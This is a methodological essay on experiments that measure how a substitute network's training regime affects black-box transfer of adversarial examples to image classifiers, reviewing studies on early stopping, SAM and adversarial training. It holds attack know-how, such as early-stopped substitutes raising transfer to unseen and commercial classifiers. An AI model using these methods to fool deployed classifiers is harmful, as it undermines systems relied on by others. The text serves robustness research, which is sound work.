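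Researchers should also identify the exact weights they attacked. According to the benchmark, torchvision, a popular library of pretrained networks, has released new ResNet weights that were trained with stronger augmentation and are more robust. Attacks on "ResNet-50" in two papers may therefore target networks that differ in robustness. A panel of standard pretrained networks also leaves out commercial services and networks trained in unusual ways, and the substitute's training regimes may rank differently on those targets.

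### Which images to attack

If the experimenter keeps only the images that every target and substitute classifies correctly when clean, all regimes have the same denominator. But if they later add a substitute with low clean accuracy, such as a very early checkpoint, the set shrinks and every other regime's rate changes. It is safer to fix the list of networks before selecting the images, and to publish the list of images kept.

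*Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) applied this filter with seven networks, including AlexNet and SqueezeNet, which are older and less accurate. Only 19,025 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set (38%) passed. Even weak networks classify these images correctly, so the images are probably harder to attack than average.

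Ozbulak and colleagues then measured how much transfer rates depend on which of these images are used. They drew 1,000 images at random, calculated the transfer rates, and repeated this 10,000 times. For a given pair of networks, the lowest and highest rates differed by up to 12.5 percentage points. They concluded that even random sampling can produce conflicting results.

That range overstates the risk for a typical experiment because it compares the two most extreme of 10,000 draws. With PGD examples made on DenseNet-121 and tested on ResNet-50, the average rate was 29.4% and the extremes were 23.9% and 35.2%. For a rate of 29.4% on 1,000 images, the usual formula gives a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The most extreme of 10,000 draws should then lie nearly four standard deviations from the average, or about 5.5 points, which is close to the observed gaps of 5.5 and 5.8 points.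 Two papers that each drew 1,000 of these images at random would differ by less than about 4 points 95% of the time. Using the same images for every regime avoids this difference.

Selecting images by difficulty has a much larger effect. Ozbulak and colleagues scored each image by dividing the second-highest class probability by the highest, so a score near 1 means that the top two classes were almost tied. With the same two networks and the same attack, the transfer rate was 7.4% for the tenth of images with the lowest scores and 69.2% for the tenth with the highest. Any step that favors high-scoring images, including keeping only those on which an attack succeeded, can therefore raise the rate by tens of percentage points.

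These rates are higher than a real attacker would achieve, because Ozbulak and colleagues tested the other networks after every step of the attack and counted a transfer if the example from any step fooled the target. An attacker without access to the target would not know which step to stop at. The contrast between easy and difficult images does not depend on this way of counting, since both groups went through the same procedure.

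They also proposed discarding the images with the highest and lowest scores, which reduced the largest range between draws from 12.5 to 7.6 points. Keeping these images and reporting the rates separately by difficulty is more useful for comparing training regimes, because a regime may help only on images that were already close to being misclassified, and discarding them would hide this.

Wang and colleagues applied the same kind of filter in July 2026 and attacked 500 of the images that passed. They warned that the most common settings, an untargeted attack with a budget of 16/255, can overstate transfer, because a perturbation that large may damage the image enough to confuse many classifiers even if they share no weakness. As evidence, they ran plain PGD on two substitutes. Examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other ordinary classifiers 6.2% of the time on average, while examples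 from an adversarially trained Swin-B, a transformer, fooled them 78.5% of the time.

This comparison shows that the rate depends strongly on the substitute, but not that general damage to the image caused the higher rate. The adversarially trained network may have found directions to which the other classifiers are sensitive. Adding random noise of the same size, or a perturbation that the attacker made for a different image, would test this directly. Ozbulak and colleagues ran a test close to the first of these. With changes of up to 38/255, random noise or a uniform shift in brightness (which they call a change in contrast) changed the prediction of at least one of the seven networks on 9,615 of the 19,025 images. At large budgets, then, some errors do not depend on the substitute. An experimenter can report the error rate under random noise alongside each transfer rate so that readers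 can see how much the attack adds.

The final measurement should use images that no substitute trained on and that the experimenter did not use to choose a checkpoint, a regularization strength or an attack setting. Otherwise the chosen regime benefits from having suited those particular images.

### Fixing the attack

The experimenter has to fix the norm, the budget, the step size and the number of steps for all substitutes. Published settings vary:

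- The 2026 benchmark takes ten steps of ε/10 in its untargeted attacks.
- Wang and colleagues list ten steps of ε/4 for attacks on classifiers.
- *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* takes 20 steps of ε/10, with ε = 0.05, or about 13/255.

These choices affect how much of the budget an attack uses. With ten steps of ε/10, a pixel value reaches the limit only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. If the sign reverses on two steps, the value moves eight steps one way and two back, ending at 60% of the budget. With steps of ε/4, four moves in the same direction reach the limit, so a value can still reach it after an early reversal.

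This matters because some training regimes make the gradient change direction more often as the attack alters the image. With small steps, attacking such a substitute would produce smaller perturbations than attacking a smoother one, even with the same nominal budget. Its lower transfer rate would then partly reflect the size of the perturbations. Reporting their average size for each regime would show whether this had happened.

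The attack should also run long enough on every substitute. If the loss on one substitute levels off after ten steps while the loss on another is still rising, slow optimization will look like poor transfer in a ten-step comparison. The experimenter can check for this by plotting the loss and the substitute success rate against the number of steps for each training regime. Wang and colleagues checked the success rate when they lowered the budget to 4/255. Their seven untargeted attacks still fooled the ResNet-50 substitute on at least 94% of images, so failure on the substitute can't explain the drop in transfer.

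The targeted results from Wang and colleagues are harder to interpret. At 16/255, one attack made the substitute predict the chosen class for only 13.6% of images, so its transfer rate of zero partly reflects its failure on the substitute. The benchmark allows 300 steps for targeted attacks, whereas Wang and colleagues list ten. Plain PGD succeeded on the substitute for 99.4% of images and still had a transfer rate of zero, but more steps might have made those examples more transferable.

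A long attack can also overfit the substitute, so rates at several step counts, say 10, 50 and 100, are worth reporting. An experimenter who wants the strongest attack for each regime can search over the attack's settings, as *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* did for its step size and number of steps. The search has to be equally thorough for every regime, because tuning an attack on the baseline and then applying it to the others would favor the baseline.

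Differences in preprocessing can change the perturbation budget, ε, without anyone noticing. Some networks accept pixel values from 0 to 255 and rescale them internally, while others expect the user to rescale them first. *Defense That Attacks* gives the example of MobileNet, whose external preprocessing maps values to a range from −1 to 1. A change of 1 on that scale covers half the range, or about 128 pixel levels. The paper adds a preprocessing layer to every model that lacks one, so that a given ε allows the same pixel change in all of them.

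The file format of the altered images also matters. An attack calculates fractional pixel values, but an ordinary image file holds whole numbers. The benchmark recommends saving examples as PNG or JPEG files before testing them, since an attacker would usually have to submit a file. PNG only rounds the values, whereas JPEG compression makes further changes that can weaken the perturbation or push it past the budget. PNG is therefore better for comparing regimes, unless the experiment also studies compression.

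### Why one budget is not enough

Differences between training regimes are easiest to see when transfer rates are neither very low nor very high. Suppose better training doubles the odds of a transfer (the ratio of successes to failures). A rate of 50% would rise to 67%, but a rate of 2% would rise only to 3.9%, and a rate of 95% only to 97.4%. A reader might conclude that training matters a great deal in the first case and hardly at all in the other two, although the odds doubled in all three.

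Ozbulak and colleagues' results show a clear ceiling effect. They made examples on AlexNet and tested them on SqueezeNet, again comparing the tenth of images with the lowest scores to the tenth with the highest. The success rates were 5.6% and 94.0% with PGD, and 90.3% and 99.5% with the momentum attack under the same 38/255 limit. The images still differed just as much in difficulty, but the stronger attack succeeded on nearly all of them. A strong attack could hide a difference between two substitutes in the same way.

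The small budget that Wang and colleagues recommend can bring transfer rates close to zero. Cutting the budget from 16/255 to 4/255 reduced the highest average transfer rate among their seven attacks from 71.9% to 14.3%. For plain PGD, the average fell to 2.8%. Its rate on the transformer ViT-B was 1.4%, or seven of the 500 images. A training regime that doubled this rate would fool ViT-B on only seven more images, too few for a reliable comparison. Small budgets reduce the effect of general damage to the image, but they require a stronger attack or many more images.

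If the success rate counts images that the target misclassifies without an attack, a defended target can show a high rate even when the attack is weak. The benchmark counts every misclassification. Under its 27 gradient-based attacks, the adversarially trained target misclassifies between 39.7% and 49.7% of images, compared with 36.5% to 95.3% for VGG-16. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, so the defended target would probably have made many of these errors without an attack. Adding momentum to iterated FGSM raised the rate by 21.4 points on VGG-16 but by only 0.9 points on the adversarially trained target.

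The remedy is to run each attack at several budgets, such as 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, and plot the curve for every target. A pilot run with the baseline substitute can show which budgets give intermediate transfer rates, such as 20% to 80%. Different targets may need different budgets. In one experiment, Gubri and colleagues used 16/255 for a target trained on robust features, 2/255 for one trained on non-robust features and 1/255 for two even more fragile targets. Each of their curves shows how transfer to one target changes as the substitute trains, but they point out that readers can't compare the heights of the curves, because the budgets differ.

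### When the attack favors one training regime

Even with a suitable budget, the measured effect of training can depend on the attack. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* compared iterated FGSM with its momentum version on two checkpoints of a ResNet-18 substitute. The fully trained checkpoint was the one with the lowest validation loss, and the other came from earlier in training. The table gives the accuracy of a separately trained ResNet-18 target on the altered images, so lower figures mean more transfer.

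| Attack | Fully trained substitute | Early-stopped substitute | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 22.40% | 2.20% | 20.20 points |
| With momentum | 15.63% | 2.23% | 13.40 points |

Momentum improved the attack on the fully trained substitute by almost 7 points but made no difference on the early-stopped one. The measured effect of early stopping is therefore one and a half times as large with iterated FGSM alone as with momentum, although the ranking is the same for both attacks.

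The authors think this happens because a smooth loss has fewer of the network-specific peaks that momentum helps an attack escape, so momentum helps less. To test this, they measured the curvature of the loss (how quickly its gradient changes) at successive checkpoints and compared it with the advantage of the momentum attack. The average correlation between the two was 0.86 across the substitute architectures.

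The correlation fits this explanation, but a ceiling effect may account for part of it. On the early-stopped ResNet-18, plain iterated FGSM cut the target's accuracy to 2.2%, so adding momentum could lower it very little further. Checkpoints from one training run also resemble their neighbors, so they are not fully independent evidence. Repeating the comparison at a smaller budget, where neither attack fools the target nearly every time, would show whether momentum still adds so little on a smooth substitute.

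A second attack should work differently from the first, so that the two do not share the same weakness. The paper also tried Transferable Adversarial Perturbations, which changes the substitute's intermediate representation of the image as much as possible instead of relying only on the final loss. Early stopping still helped against the ResNet-18 target, lowering its accuracy from 22.83% to 13.44%. But this gain of about 9 points was less than half the gain with iterated FGSM, and the best checkpoint for this attack could differ from the best one for the others. A reasonable minimum would be to run plain PGD and one attack of a different kind on every regime. If the two attacks work better with different regimes, the experimenter can claim only that each regime suits a particular attack.

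## Training the substitutes so that only the regime differs

Once the targets, images and attack are fixed, the experimenter has to train substitutes that differ only in their training regime. In published comparisons, the substitutes often differ in other ways too, because training many networks takes a lot of compute and ready-made ones are free to download.

### Architecture, data, schedule and starting point

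All regimes should use the same architecture, because otherwise an advantage that comes from the network's design can look like an effect of training. Downloaded networks seldom meet this condition. *The Scissors Effect* (2026), a study of attacks that resize the image at random, uses nine robust CIFAR-10 substitutes from RobustBench, a public collection of defended networks. They have seven different architectures, and several were trained on extra data, in one case 50 million synthetic images. This variety supports the paper's claim that its result does not depend on one architecture or recipe, but it makes it impossible to isolate the effect of a particular recipe.

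*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by robustness and drew one at random from each tenth of the ranking. The correlations between a substitute's robustness and the transfer of its examples were between −0.5 and 0.5, and the paper concluded that robustness was not a significant factor. Ten networks are too few to support that conclusion. A measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9, and the networks also differed in other ways, which adds noise that could hide a real relationship.

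The training images and labels should stay the same too, unless the experiment varies them. Changing the data can force another change. When Gubri and colleagues trained substitutes on a version of CIFAR-10 that contained mostly non-robust features, training became unstable, so they halved the initial learning rate. This matters little to their argument, which concerns when transfer peaks during training, but it would confound a comparison of how high the peaks are.

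A mismatched learning-rate schedule can make a training method look worse than it is, because its network is tested only partway through training. *No Train No Gain* (2023), which tested ways to speed up the training of language models, explains that networks tend to perform best only after the learning rate has fully decayed. It recommends training every method to a fixed budget and tying the decay to the same unit as the budget. A mismatch can also make a method look better at transfer, since a checkpoint from just after a drop in the learning rate may transfer better than the finished network. Gubri and colleagues had to choose a schedule for LookSAM, a version of SAM that saves computation by computing the extra gradient only at every fifth update. LookSAM is unstable early in training, so its inventors raised the learning rate gradually at the start. Gubri and colleagues instead kept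 the schedule that all their other substitutes used and ran full SAM for the first three epochs.

The starting weights matter because a network that has already learned another task may respond differently to the same regularizer. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 from random weights for 200 epochs. On ImageNette, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet for 50 epochs. SAM gave higher untargeted transfer rates than input gradient regularization in nearly every CIFAR-10 test and lower rates in nearly every ImageNette test. This reversal may not be due to the images, because the architecture, image size, training length and starting weights also differed. Training the ImageNette substitutes from random weights as well would show how much the starting weights contributed.

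Zhang and colleagues also compared downloaded vision transformers. Examples made on a ViT-B/16 trained with SAM transferred to all six targets better than examples made on the standard version, by 11 to 32 points. But the standard version was pretrained on a larger dataset, then fine-tuned with Mixup and another strong augmentation, while the SAM version was trained from scratch without either augmentation. Zhang and colleagues argue elsewhere that augmentation reduces transfer, so by their own account some of the gain probably comes from leaving it out. The comparison supports their claim that the usual way of training transformers limits transfer, but it does not show how much of the gain comes from SAM.

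### Seeds, strengths and equal tuning

Each regime needs several seeds, but even careful papers sometimes train only one substitute. Gubri and colleagues trained three per regime for their main CIFAR-10 comparisons, but only one for each combination of seven weight-decay values and three architectures, so small differences between neighboring weight-decay values mean little. In the main comparisons they also drew new test images for each seed, so their error bars combine variation between networks with variation between images. Using the same images for every seed limits the spread to variation between networks.

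If every regime uses the same list of seeds, seed 1 always gives the same initial weights and image order, and the experimenter can compare regimes seed by seed. Matching seeds may cancel little of the noise, since small changes in training can make two networks diverge, but it takes no extra work.

Testing a single strength can lead an experimenter to dismiss a method that works at another. Zhang and colleagues tried five strengths of each augmentation and gradient penalty, and seven training budgets for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Gubri and colleagues found that the best SAM radius for transfer was several times the usual 0.05, so a test at the usual value alone would have understated what SAM can do. (Their main text gives the larger radius as 0.3 and their table of settings gives 0.4, so anyone repeating the work should try both.)

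Every method should also get the same amount of tuning. The same issue arises when comparing optimizers, the algorithms that update a network's weights. *DeepOBS* (2019), a benchmark for optimizers, recommends equal tuning compute, especially when some methods have more settings than others. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) also treats the effort needed to find good settings as part of a method's performance. When *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tuned 11 optimizers for language models equally carefully, most of the reported advantages over AdamW, the standard choice, disappeared.

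Tuning one method more than another makes it look better even if the two are equally good. Suppose that every setting has the same true transfer rate and that measured rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one network per setting, the best of five strengths will measure about 3.5 points above the true rate on average, while a baseline tested at one setting will average the true rate.

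The regimes must also be tuned for the same goal. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) shows that two searches over identical settings can give an unfair comparison if one is used to find the lowest error and the other the fastest training. In transfer experiments, the usual mismatch is that one regime is tuned for clean accuracy and another for transfer. Gubri and colleagues tuned SAM's radius for transfer on their own validation targets, but for light adversarial training on CIFAR-10 they reused the settings an earlier paper found best. Part of SAM's lead over adversarial training in their results could therefore come from tuning.

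### Accuracy and compute

A heavily regularized network may transfer badly because it has not learned the task. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues limited the strength of their gradient penalties so that every regularized network stayed above 90% clean accuracy. The resulting accuracies ranged from 90.1% to 95.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 90.6% to 96.9% on ImageNette.

An accuracy floor also limits what the experiment can show, because it removes the strongest settings and could remove most of the adversarial training regime. The two robust ResNet-18 networks in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* had clean accuracies of about 80%, so a 90% floor would exclude both. The experimenter should set the floor before measuring any transfer, and report the networks below it separately instead of dropping them. Some accuracy gaps need no correction. On ImageNet, SAM with a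 large radius lowered ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 69.8% to 67.9%, so if the SAM network's examples transfer more often, higher accuracy can't be the reason.

Regimes with the same number of epochs can require very different amounts of computation, and a reader may credit the method for gains that extra computation would have produced anyway. Gubri and colleagues count forward and backward passes relative to ordinary training. SAM needs twice as many, and LookSAM about 1.2 times as many. Adversarial training needs one forward and backward pass for each step of its inner attack and another for the weight update, so it needs four times as many passes with a three-step attack and eight times as many with a seven-step one.

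Training with SAM for 150 epochs takes as much compute as ordinary training for 300. Longer training can reduce transfer, so doubling the baseline's epochs to match SAM's compute could make the baseline weaker. A better control is to train one baseline for 150 epochs and another for 300, each with a complete learning-rate schedule, and compare SAM with whichever transfers better.

Searching for the best epoch also takes compute, which should be counted. On CIFAR-10, Gubri and colleagues put the compute for early stopping at 0.36 of a full training run, or 54 epochs out of 150. To find epoch 54, however, they attacked 1,000 images at every epoch. If they used their standard 50-step attack, the search took 50 × 1,000 × 150 = 7.5 million passes through the network, as many as training for 150 epochs on 50,000 images. Anyone who already knows the best epoch can skip the search, so the figures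 with and without it are both worth reporting.

### Two meanings of "fully trained"

Papers on early stopping compare an earlier checkpoint with a "fully trained" one, but they define "fully trained" differently. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* uses the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, so an undertrained checkpoint must come from earlier in training and have a higher validation loss. Gubri and colleagues use the final checkpoint, from epoch 150 on CIFAR-10 and epoch 90 on ImageNet.

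The two definitions often pick similar checkpoints. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, the lowest validation loss came between epochs 80 and 89 of 90 with the standard optimizer. With Adam, which adapts the learning rate for each weight, it came at epoch 27. Early stopping helped less with Adam, which the paper attributes to how Adam sets learning rates. The definition of undertrained may also have contributed. In the paper's standard schedule, the learning rate first drops at epoch 30, and the best checkpoints for transfer came soon after a drop. If the Adam run followed that schedule, every checkpoint that counted as undertrained came before the first drop. Plotting the whole training curve with both baselines marked would avoid this ambiguity.

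A weak baseline exaggerates the gain from every other regime, so the baseline is worth checking against networks that someone else trained. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* did this by making examples on its target networks, which another group had trained for 350 epochs, and testing them on the other targets. With iterated FGSM, examples from the other group's ResNet-18 left the targets' accuracy 3 to 9 points higher than examples from the paper's own fully trained ResNet-18. The paper's baseline therefore produced the stronger attack, so it cannot have inflated the gain from early stopping.

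### Choosing a checkpoint without the test targets

Selection leakage occurs when an experimenter uses the target panel to choose a checkpoint, by testing many and reporting the best one. Some of the best checkpoint's lead is luck, so its reported transfer rate will be too high on average. A real attacker also could not choose a checkpoint this way without querying the target.

*Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* chose its best checkpoints in this way, from attacks on every second epoch. This probably inflated its results only slightly, because it tested 10,000 images. At an accuracy near 22%, the sampling error has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. Even if the errors of 45 checkpoints were independent, chance would improve the best result by only about 0.9 points, far less than early stopping did on CIFAR-10. The paper also found that the best epoch was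 similar for all targets under most attacks, so an attacker could have found it using other networks. With 1,000 images and rates near 50%, however, the same procedure could add up to 3.5 points, enough to reverse a close ranking.

Gubri and colleagues avoided the leak by choosing the epoch with a separate panel of targets, which included VGG-16, DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-50 that they had trained independently. At each epoch, they made 1,000 adversarial examples from validation images and tested them on this panel. They selected epoch 54 on CIFAR-10 and epoch 66 on ImageNet, and then measured transfer to the ten test targets. The best CIFAR-10 epoch for each test target was between 51 and 55, so they lost little transfer by choosing without the test targets. The two panels share several architecture families, though, and the chosen epoch could suit targets from other families less well.

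Checkpoints from one run are also a poor replacement for separate runs. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) adversarially trained one network on CIFAR-10 and another on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and saved copies from the three epochs before the last. They also trained three more networks by the same method with different seeds. Examples from the earlier copies fooled the final network more than 93% as often as they fooled the copies themselves, and they transferred better than examples from the other seeds. Ordinary training may behave somewhat differently, and Zheng and colleagues note that weights change drastically early in training, but neighboring checkpoints from late in a run are probably near-duplicates.

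Treating them as independent makes weak evidence look strong. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* calculates correlations across the epochs of each run and reports p-values below 0.001. Suppose that a run supplies 45 checkpoints, and that each of the two quantities has a correlation of 0.9 between one checkpoint and the next. A standard approximation for the effective number of independent observations gives

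$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx 45 \times \frac{1 - 0.9^2}{1 + 0.9^2} \approx 4.7$$

With about five observations, even a correlation of 0.85 would not be significant at the 5% level. To compare early stopping with full training, the experimenter should compute one difference per run, between the chosen checkpoint and the baseline, and use the number of runs as the sample size.

### A worked design

Suppose an experimenter compares five regimes on CIFAR-10, training ResNet-18 substitutes at three strengths per regime with three seeds per strength. This makes 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 substitutes. Ordinary training is the middle setting for weight decay, so it does not need a separate regime.

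| Regime | Three strengths | Training runs | Cost, in ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.0001, 0.0005 (baseline), 0.001 | 9 | 9 |
| Early stopping | Baseline runs at epochs 49, 54 and 104 of 150 | 0 | 0 |
| SAM | ρ = 0.05, 0.15, 0.3 | 9 | 18 |
| Mixup | 10%, 50%, 90% of samples | 9 | 9 |
| Adversarial training, seven-step attack | L2 budgets of 0.03, 0.1, 0.5 | 9 | 72 |
| Total | | 36 | 108 |

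The nine early-stopped substitutes are checkpoints from the three baseline runs, so they need no further training. Adversarial training takes two-thirds of the compute.

Attacking the 45 substitutes at three budgets produces 135 sets of adversarial examples. Testing each set on eight targets gives 1,080 transfer rates. The full record should have one line per rate, with the regime, strength, seed, checkpoint, target, budget, number of errors and number of images. A second file can hold each substitute's clean accuracy, training compute and success rates. For readers, one table per budget is enough, with 15 rows for the settings and eight columns for the targets. Each cell gives the mean and standard deviation over three seeds.

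To test whether a regime changes transfer, the experimenter picks one budget in advance and averages each substitute's rates over the eight targets. This reduces the 1,080 rates to 45. They choose the best strength of each regime on a separate validation panel, then subtract the baseline's rate from the regime's rate for each seed. If the differences for SAM were 9, 7 and 8 points, the mean gain would be 8 points, with a 95% interval of ±2.5. There are only five comparisons, one per regime, so the correction for multiple tests is small.

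The other rates are useful for narrower questions. Those at a regime's three strengths show whether transfer rises steadily or peaks in the middle, and the separate columns show whether a gain holds for every target. An average over a regime's strengths is not useful for ranking regimes, because it depends on which strengths the experimenter happened to include. A ρ of 0.15 and a Mixup share of 50% are both middle settings, but they are not necessarily equally strong.

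Three seeds per setting are enough to detect only fairly large effects. If the standard deviation between seeds is 3 points and matching the seeds cancels none of it, the interval for a difference between two settings is about ±6.8 points. Estimating the spread from all 12 separately trained settings would narrow this to about ±5, but only if the spread is similar in every setting, which it may not be. In Zhang and colleagues' untargeted tests on VGG-16 at 8/255, the error bars were ±0.8 for SAM, ±3.5 for ordinary training and ±5.3 for explicit gradient regularization. With a standard deviation of 3 points, narrowing the interval to ±2 points would take about 17 seeds per setting.

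Chance differences between networks can also affect which strength is chosen and then inflate its test results. If SAM's three networks at ρ = 0.3 happen to be unusually good substitutes, they will score highest on the validation targets and score well on the test targets too. Gubri and colleagues guarded against this by tuning ρ on one group of substitutes and reporting results from three others. Here, the experimenter could train networks from three new seeds for the baseline and for the chosen strength of each regime. This takes at most 15 more runs, since the early-stopped checkpoints again come from the baseline, and uses as much compute as 39 ordinary runs.

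## What happens when the substitute's training is stopped early

The transfer rate of adversarial examples made on a substitute network often peaks long before training ends, even though the network's accuracy on clean images usually rises or holds steady until the end.

In 2016, Papernot and colleagues found that extra training did not reliably make a substitute more useful. Their attacker has no large training set and can only query the target for image labels. The attacker starts with about 100 images, gets their labels from the target, and trains a substitute from scratch for ten epochs. The attacker then shifts each image slightly in the direction that most changes the substitute's score for the image's label, adds the shifted copies to the collection, and starts another round with twice as many images. The researchers call these rounds "substitute epochs", although each contains ten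 ordinary epochs. The table gives the clean accuracy of two substitutes for a commercial digit classifier, one started from MNIST test images and the other from digits the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad.

| Starting images | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24.9% | 41.4% | 65.4% | 74.9% | 80.4% | 79.2% | 81.2% |
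| Hand-drawn | 18.7% | 19.9% | 29.8% | 36.9% | 40.6% | 57.0% | 67.0% |

After round 6, FGSM examples with a budget of 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1) fooled the target 84.24% of the time when made with the first substitute and 78.72% when made with the second. The two substitutes differed by 14 points in accuracy but by less than 6 points in transfer rate. On traffic signs, examples from a substitute with 60% accuracy transferred about as well as, or better than, those from two substitutes with 71% accuracy.

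For one architecture, Papernot and colleagues found that additional rounds improved transfer by 3% to 9% at budgets up to 0.3, as they had expected, but reduced it by less than 1% at budgets of 0.4 and above. The experiment does not isolate training time, because every round also doubles the number of images and gives the attacker more of the target's labels. Measuring the effect of training time requires keeping the data fixed and comparing checkpoints from a single run.

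### The size of the gain

*Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) first compared substitutes from different stages of training using two separately trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. One network was the substitute and the other was the target, and a checkpoint of each was saved every third epoch. Adversarial examples made with substitutes from between epochs 20 and 40 of 90 worked best against almost every checkpoint of the target. The advantage of early checkpoints therefore does not come from their similarity to undertrained targets.

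The paper's next experiment used fully trained targets of five architectures. The table below gives their accuracy on examples that the momentum attack made on a ResNet-18 substitute with ε = 0.05, or about 13/255. Lower accuracy means more transfer, and random guessing would give 10%.

| Target | Early-stopped substitute | Fully trained substitute |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2.23% | 15.63% |
| SENet-18 | 2.23% | 16.00% |
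| MobileNetV2 | 2.74% | 18.76% |
| GoogLeNet | 5.62% | 26.64% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.24% | 15.87% |

Using an early-stopped checkpoint helped more than switching to a stronger attack. The strongest earlier method in this setting, the Intermediate Level Attack, takes a finished adversarial example and increases its effect on one of the substitute's inner layers. It reduced the targets' average accuracy from 25.2% to 11.6% when applied to iterated FGSM examples from the fully trained ResNet-18. Plain iterated FGSM on the early-stopped checkpoint reduced average accuracy to 3.1%.

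The gains on ImageNet were smaller and depended on the substitute. The averages below again cover five targets, with the same attack and budget.

| Substitute | Early-stopped | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9.4% | 13.0% |
| SENet-18 | 11.9% | 15.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 22.4% | 22.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 14.3% | 21.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.7% | 19.1% |

Early stopping could add little against the ResNet-18 target, because examples from the fully trained ResNet-18 substitute had already cut that target's accuracy to 4.4%. Examples from MobileNetV2 had more room to improve, since they left the targets at 22% accuracy, but early stopping did not improve them either. The paper attributes this exception to MobileNetV2's loss curvature, which did not dip at intermediate epochs.

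Early stopping also did not improve transfer between two adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks that could resist iterative attacks. It did help when a weaker method of adversarial training had left the networks open to such attacks. The paper concludes that the effect is limited to non-robust networks. But the training schedule may also have contributed, because the robust networks trained for 45 epochs with a cyclic learning rate and the ordinary ones for 90 epochs with two sudden drops in the rate.

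Gubri and colleagues later measured the gain from early stopping without selection leakage. With a ResNet-50 substitute and a perturbation limit of 4/255, the average success rate over ten CIFAR-10 targets was 56.1% for the final checkpoint and 70.2% for the early-stopped one. On ImageNet, the rates were 17.8% and 20.0%. Another CIFAR-10 comparison in the same paper, with the same architecture and epoch, gives 56.6% and 67.7%, so the gain on CIFAR-10 is about 11 to 14 points.

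They also give rates for individual targets at three budgets. The averages below cover all ten ImageNet targets and the nine CIFAR-10 targets that have separate figures.

| Budget | CIFAR-10, final | CIFAR-10, early-stopped | ImageNet, final | ImageNet, early-stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 27% | 30% | 7% | 9% |
| 4/255 | 57% | 71% | 18% | 20% |
| 8/255 | 84% | 96% | 35% | 38% |

Early stopping gains only 3 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, so an experimenter who tested only that budget might have dismissed it. On ImageNet the gain is small even at 8/255, where a baseline of 35% leaves plenty of room for improvement, so the choice of budget cannot explain the small gain. The ImageNet figures are also less certain because Gubri and colleagues do not describe repeating those experiments with different seeds.

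The targets that benefit most from early stopping also differ between the two datasets. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, early stopping raised the success rate from 81.2% to 87.8% on a separately trained ResNet-50 and from 26.3% to 44.3% on VGG-19, a very different architecture. This multiplied the odds of success by 1.7 on the ResNet-50 and by 2.2 on VGG-19. On ImageNet, the ResNet-50 gained more, going from 44.5% to 51.5%, while VGG-19 went from 16.2% to 18.4%. The success rates on the two vision transformers barely changed, with one rising slightly and the other falling slightly.

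### Why the two gains are not comparable

In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, early stopping raised the targets' average error rate by 22 points with iterated FGSM on CIFAR-10, compared with 14 points in the main result of Gubri and colleagues. The larger gain does not show that the first method of stopping early was better, because the first figure comes from a budget of about 13/255 and the second from 4/255. The budget can affect the gain, which changes from 3 to 14 points between two budgets in the table above. The first figure also counts errors on all test images, including those the targets misclassify without an attack, while the second uses only images that every target classifies correctly before the attack. The studies use different substitutes, targets and definitions of "fully trained".

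The baselines also differed in strength. At 8/255, Gubri and colleagues' final checkpoint already fooled its targets 84% of the time. The fully trained ResNet-18 in the 2020 experiments fooled its targets only 75% of the time, despite the larger budget. One possible reason is that Gubri and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 targets with the same settings as the baseline substitute, whereas the 2020 targets had trained for longer on a different schedule.

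A fair comparison would test both substitutes against the same set of classifiers at several perturbation budgets. Until someone does this, the two experiments support the direction of the effect on CIFAR-10 but don't establish one figure for its size.

### The peak follows the learning rate

Both sets of experiments found the best checkpoint shortly after a drop in the learning rate. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, the rate fell to a tenth of its value at epochs 30 and 60. The researchers tried four other initial rates, and each time the best epoch was between 30 and 35 or between 60 and 65. Intermediate checkpoints also kept their advantage at all five batch sizes tested, from 32 to 512 images. With a cyclic learning rate, which rises and falls repeatedly, transfer went up and down with the cycle.

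In Gubri and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the learning rate dropped at epochs 50 and 100. Transfer jumped after both drops, and the rate for every target was highest between epochs 51 and 55. On ImageNet, the learning rate dropped at epochs 30 and 60, and transfer to each convolutional target was highest at epoch 31, 35, 62 or 67.

This pattern could be a coincidence if networks reached their best state about a third of the way through training. To test this, Gubri and colleagues trained five CIFAR-10 substitutes whose learning rate dropped once, at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125, and a sixth with a constant rate. In all five, transfer peaked soon after the drop. The peaks were of similar height except the one after the epoch-25 drop, which was lower because the network was still in its initial phase of rapid learning. With the constant rate, transfer leveled off without a peak.

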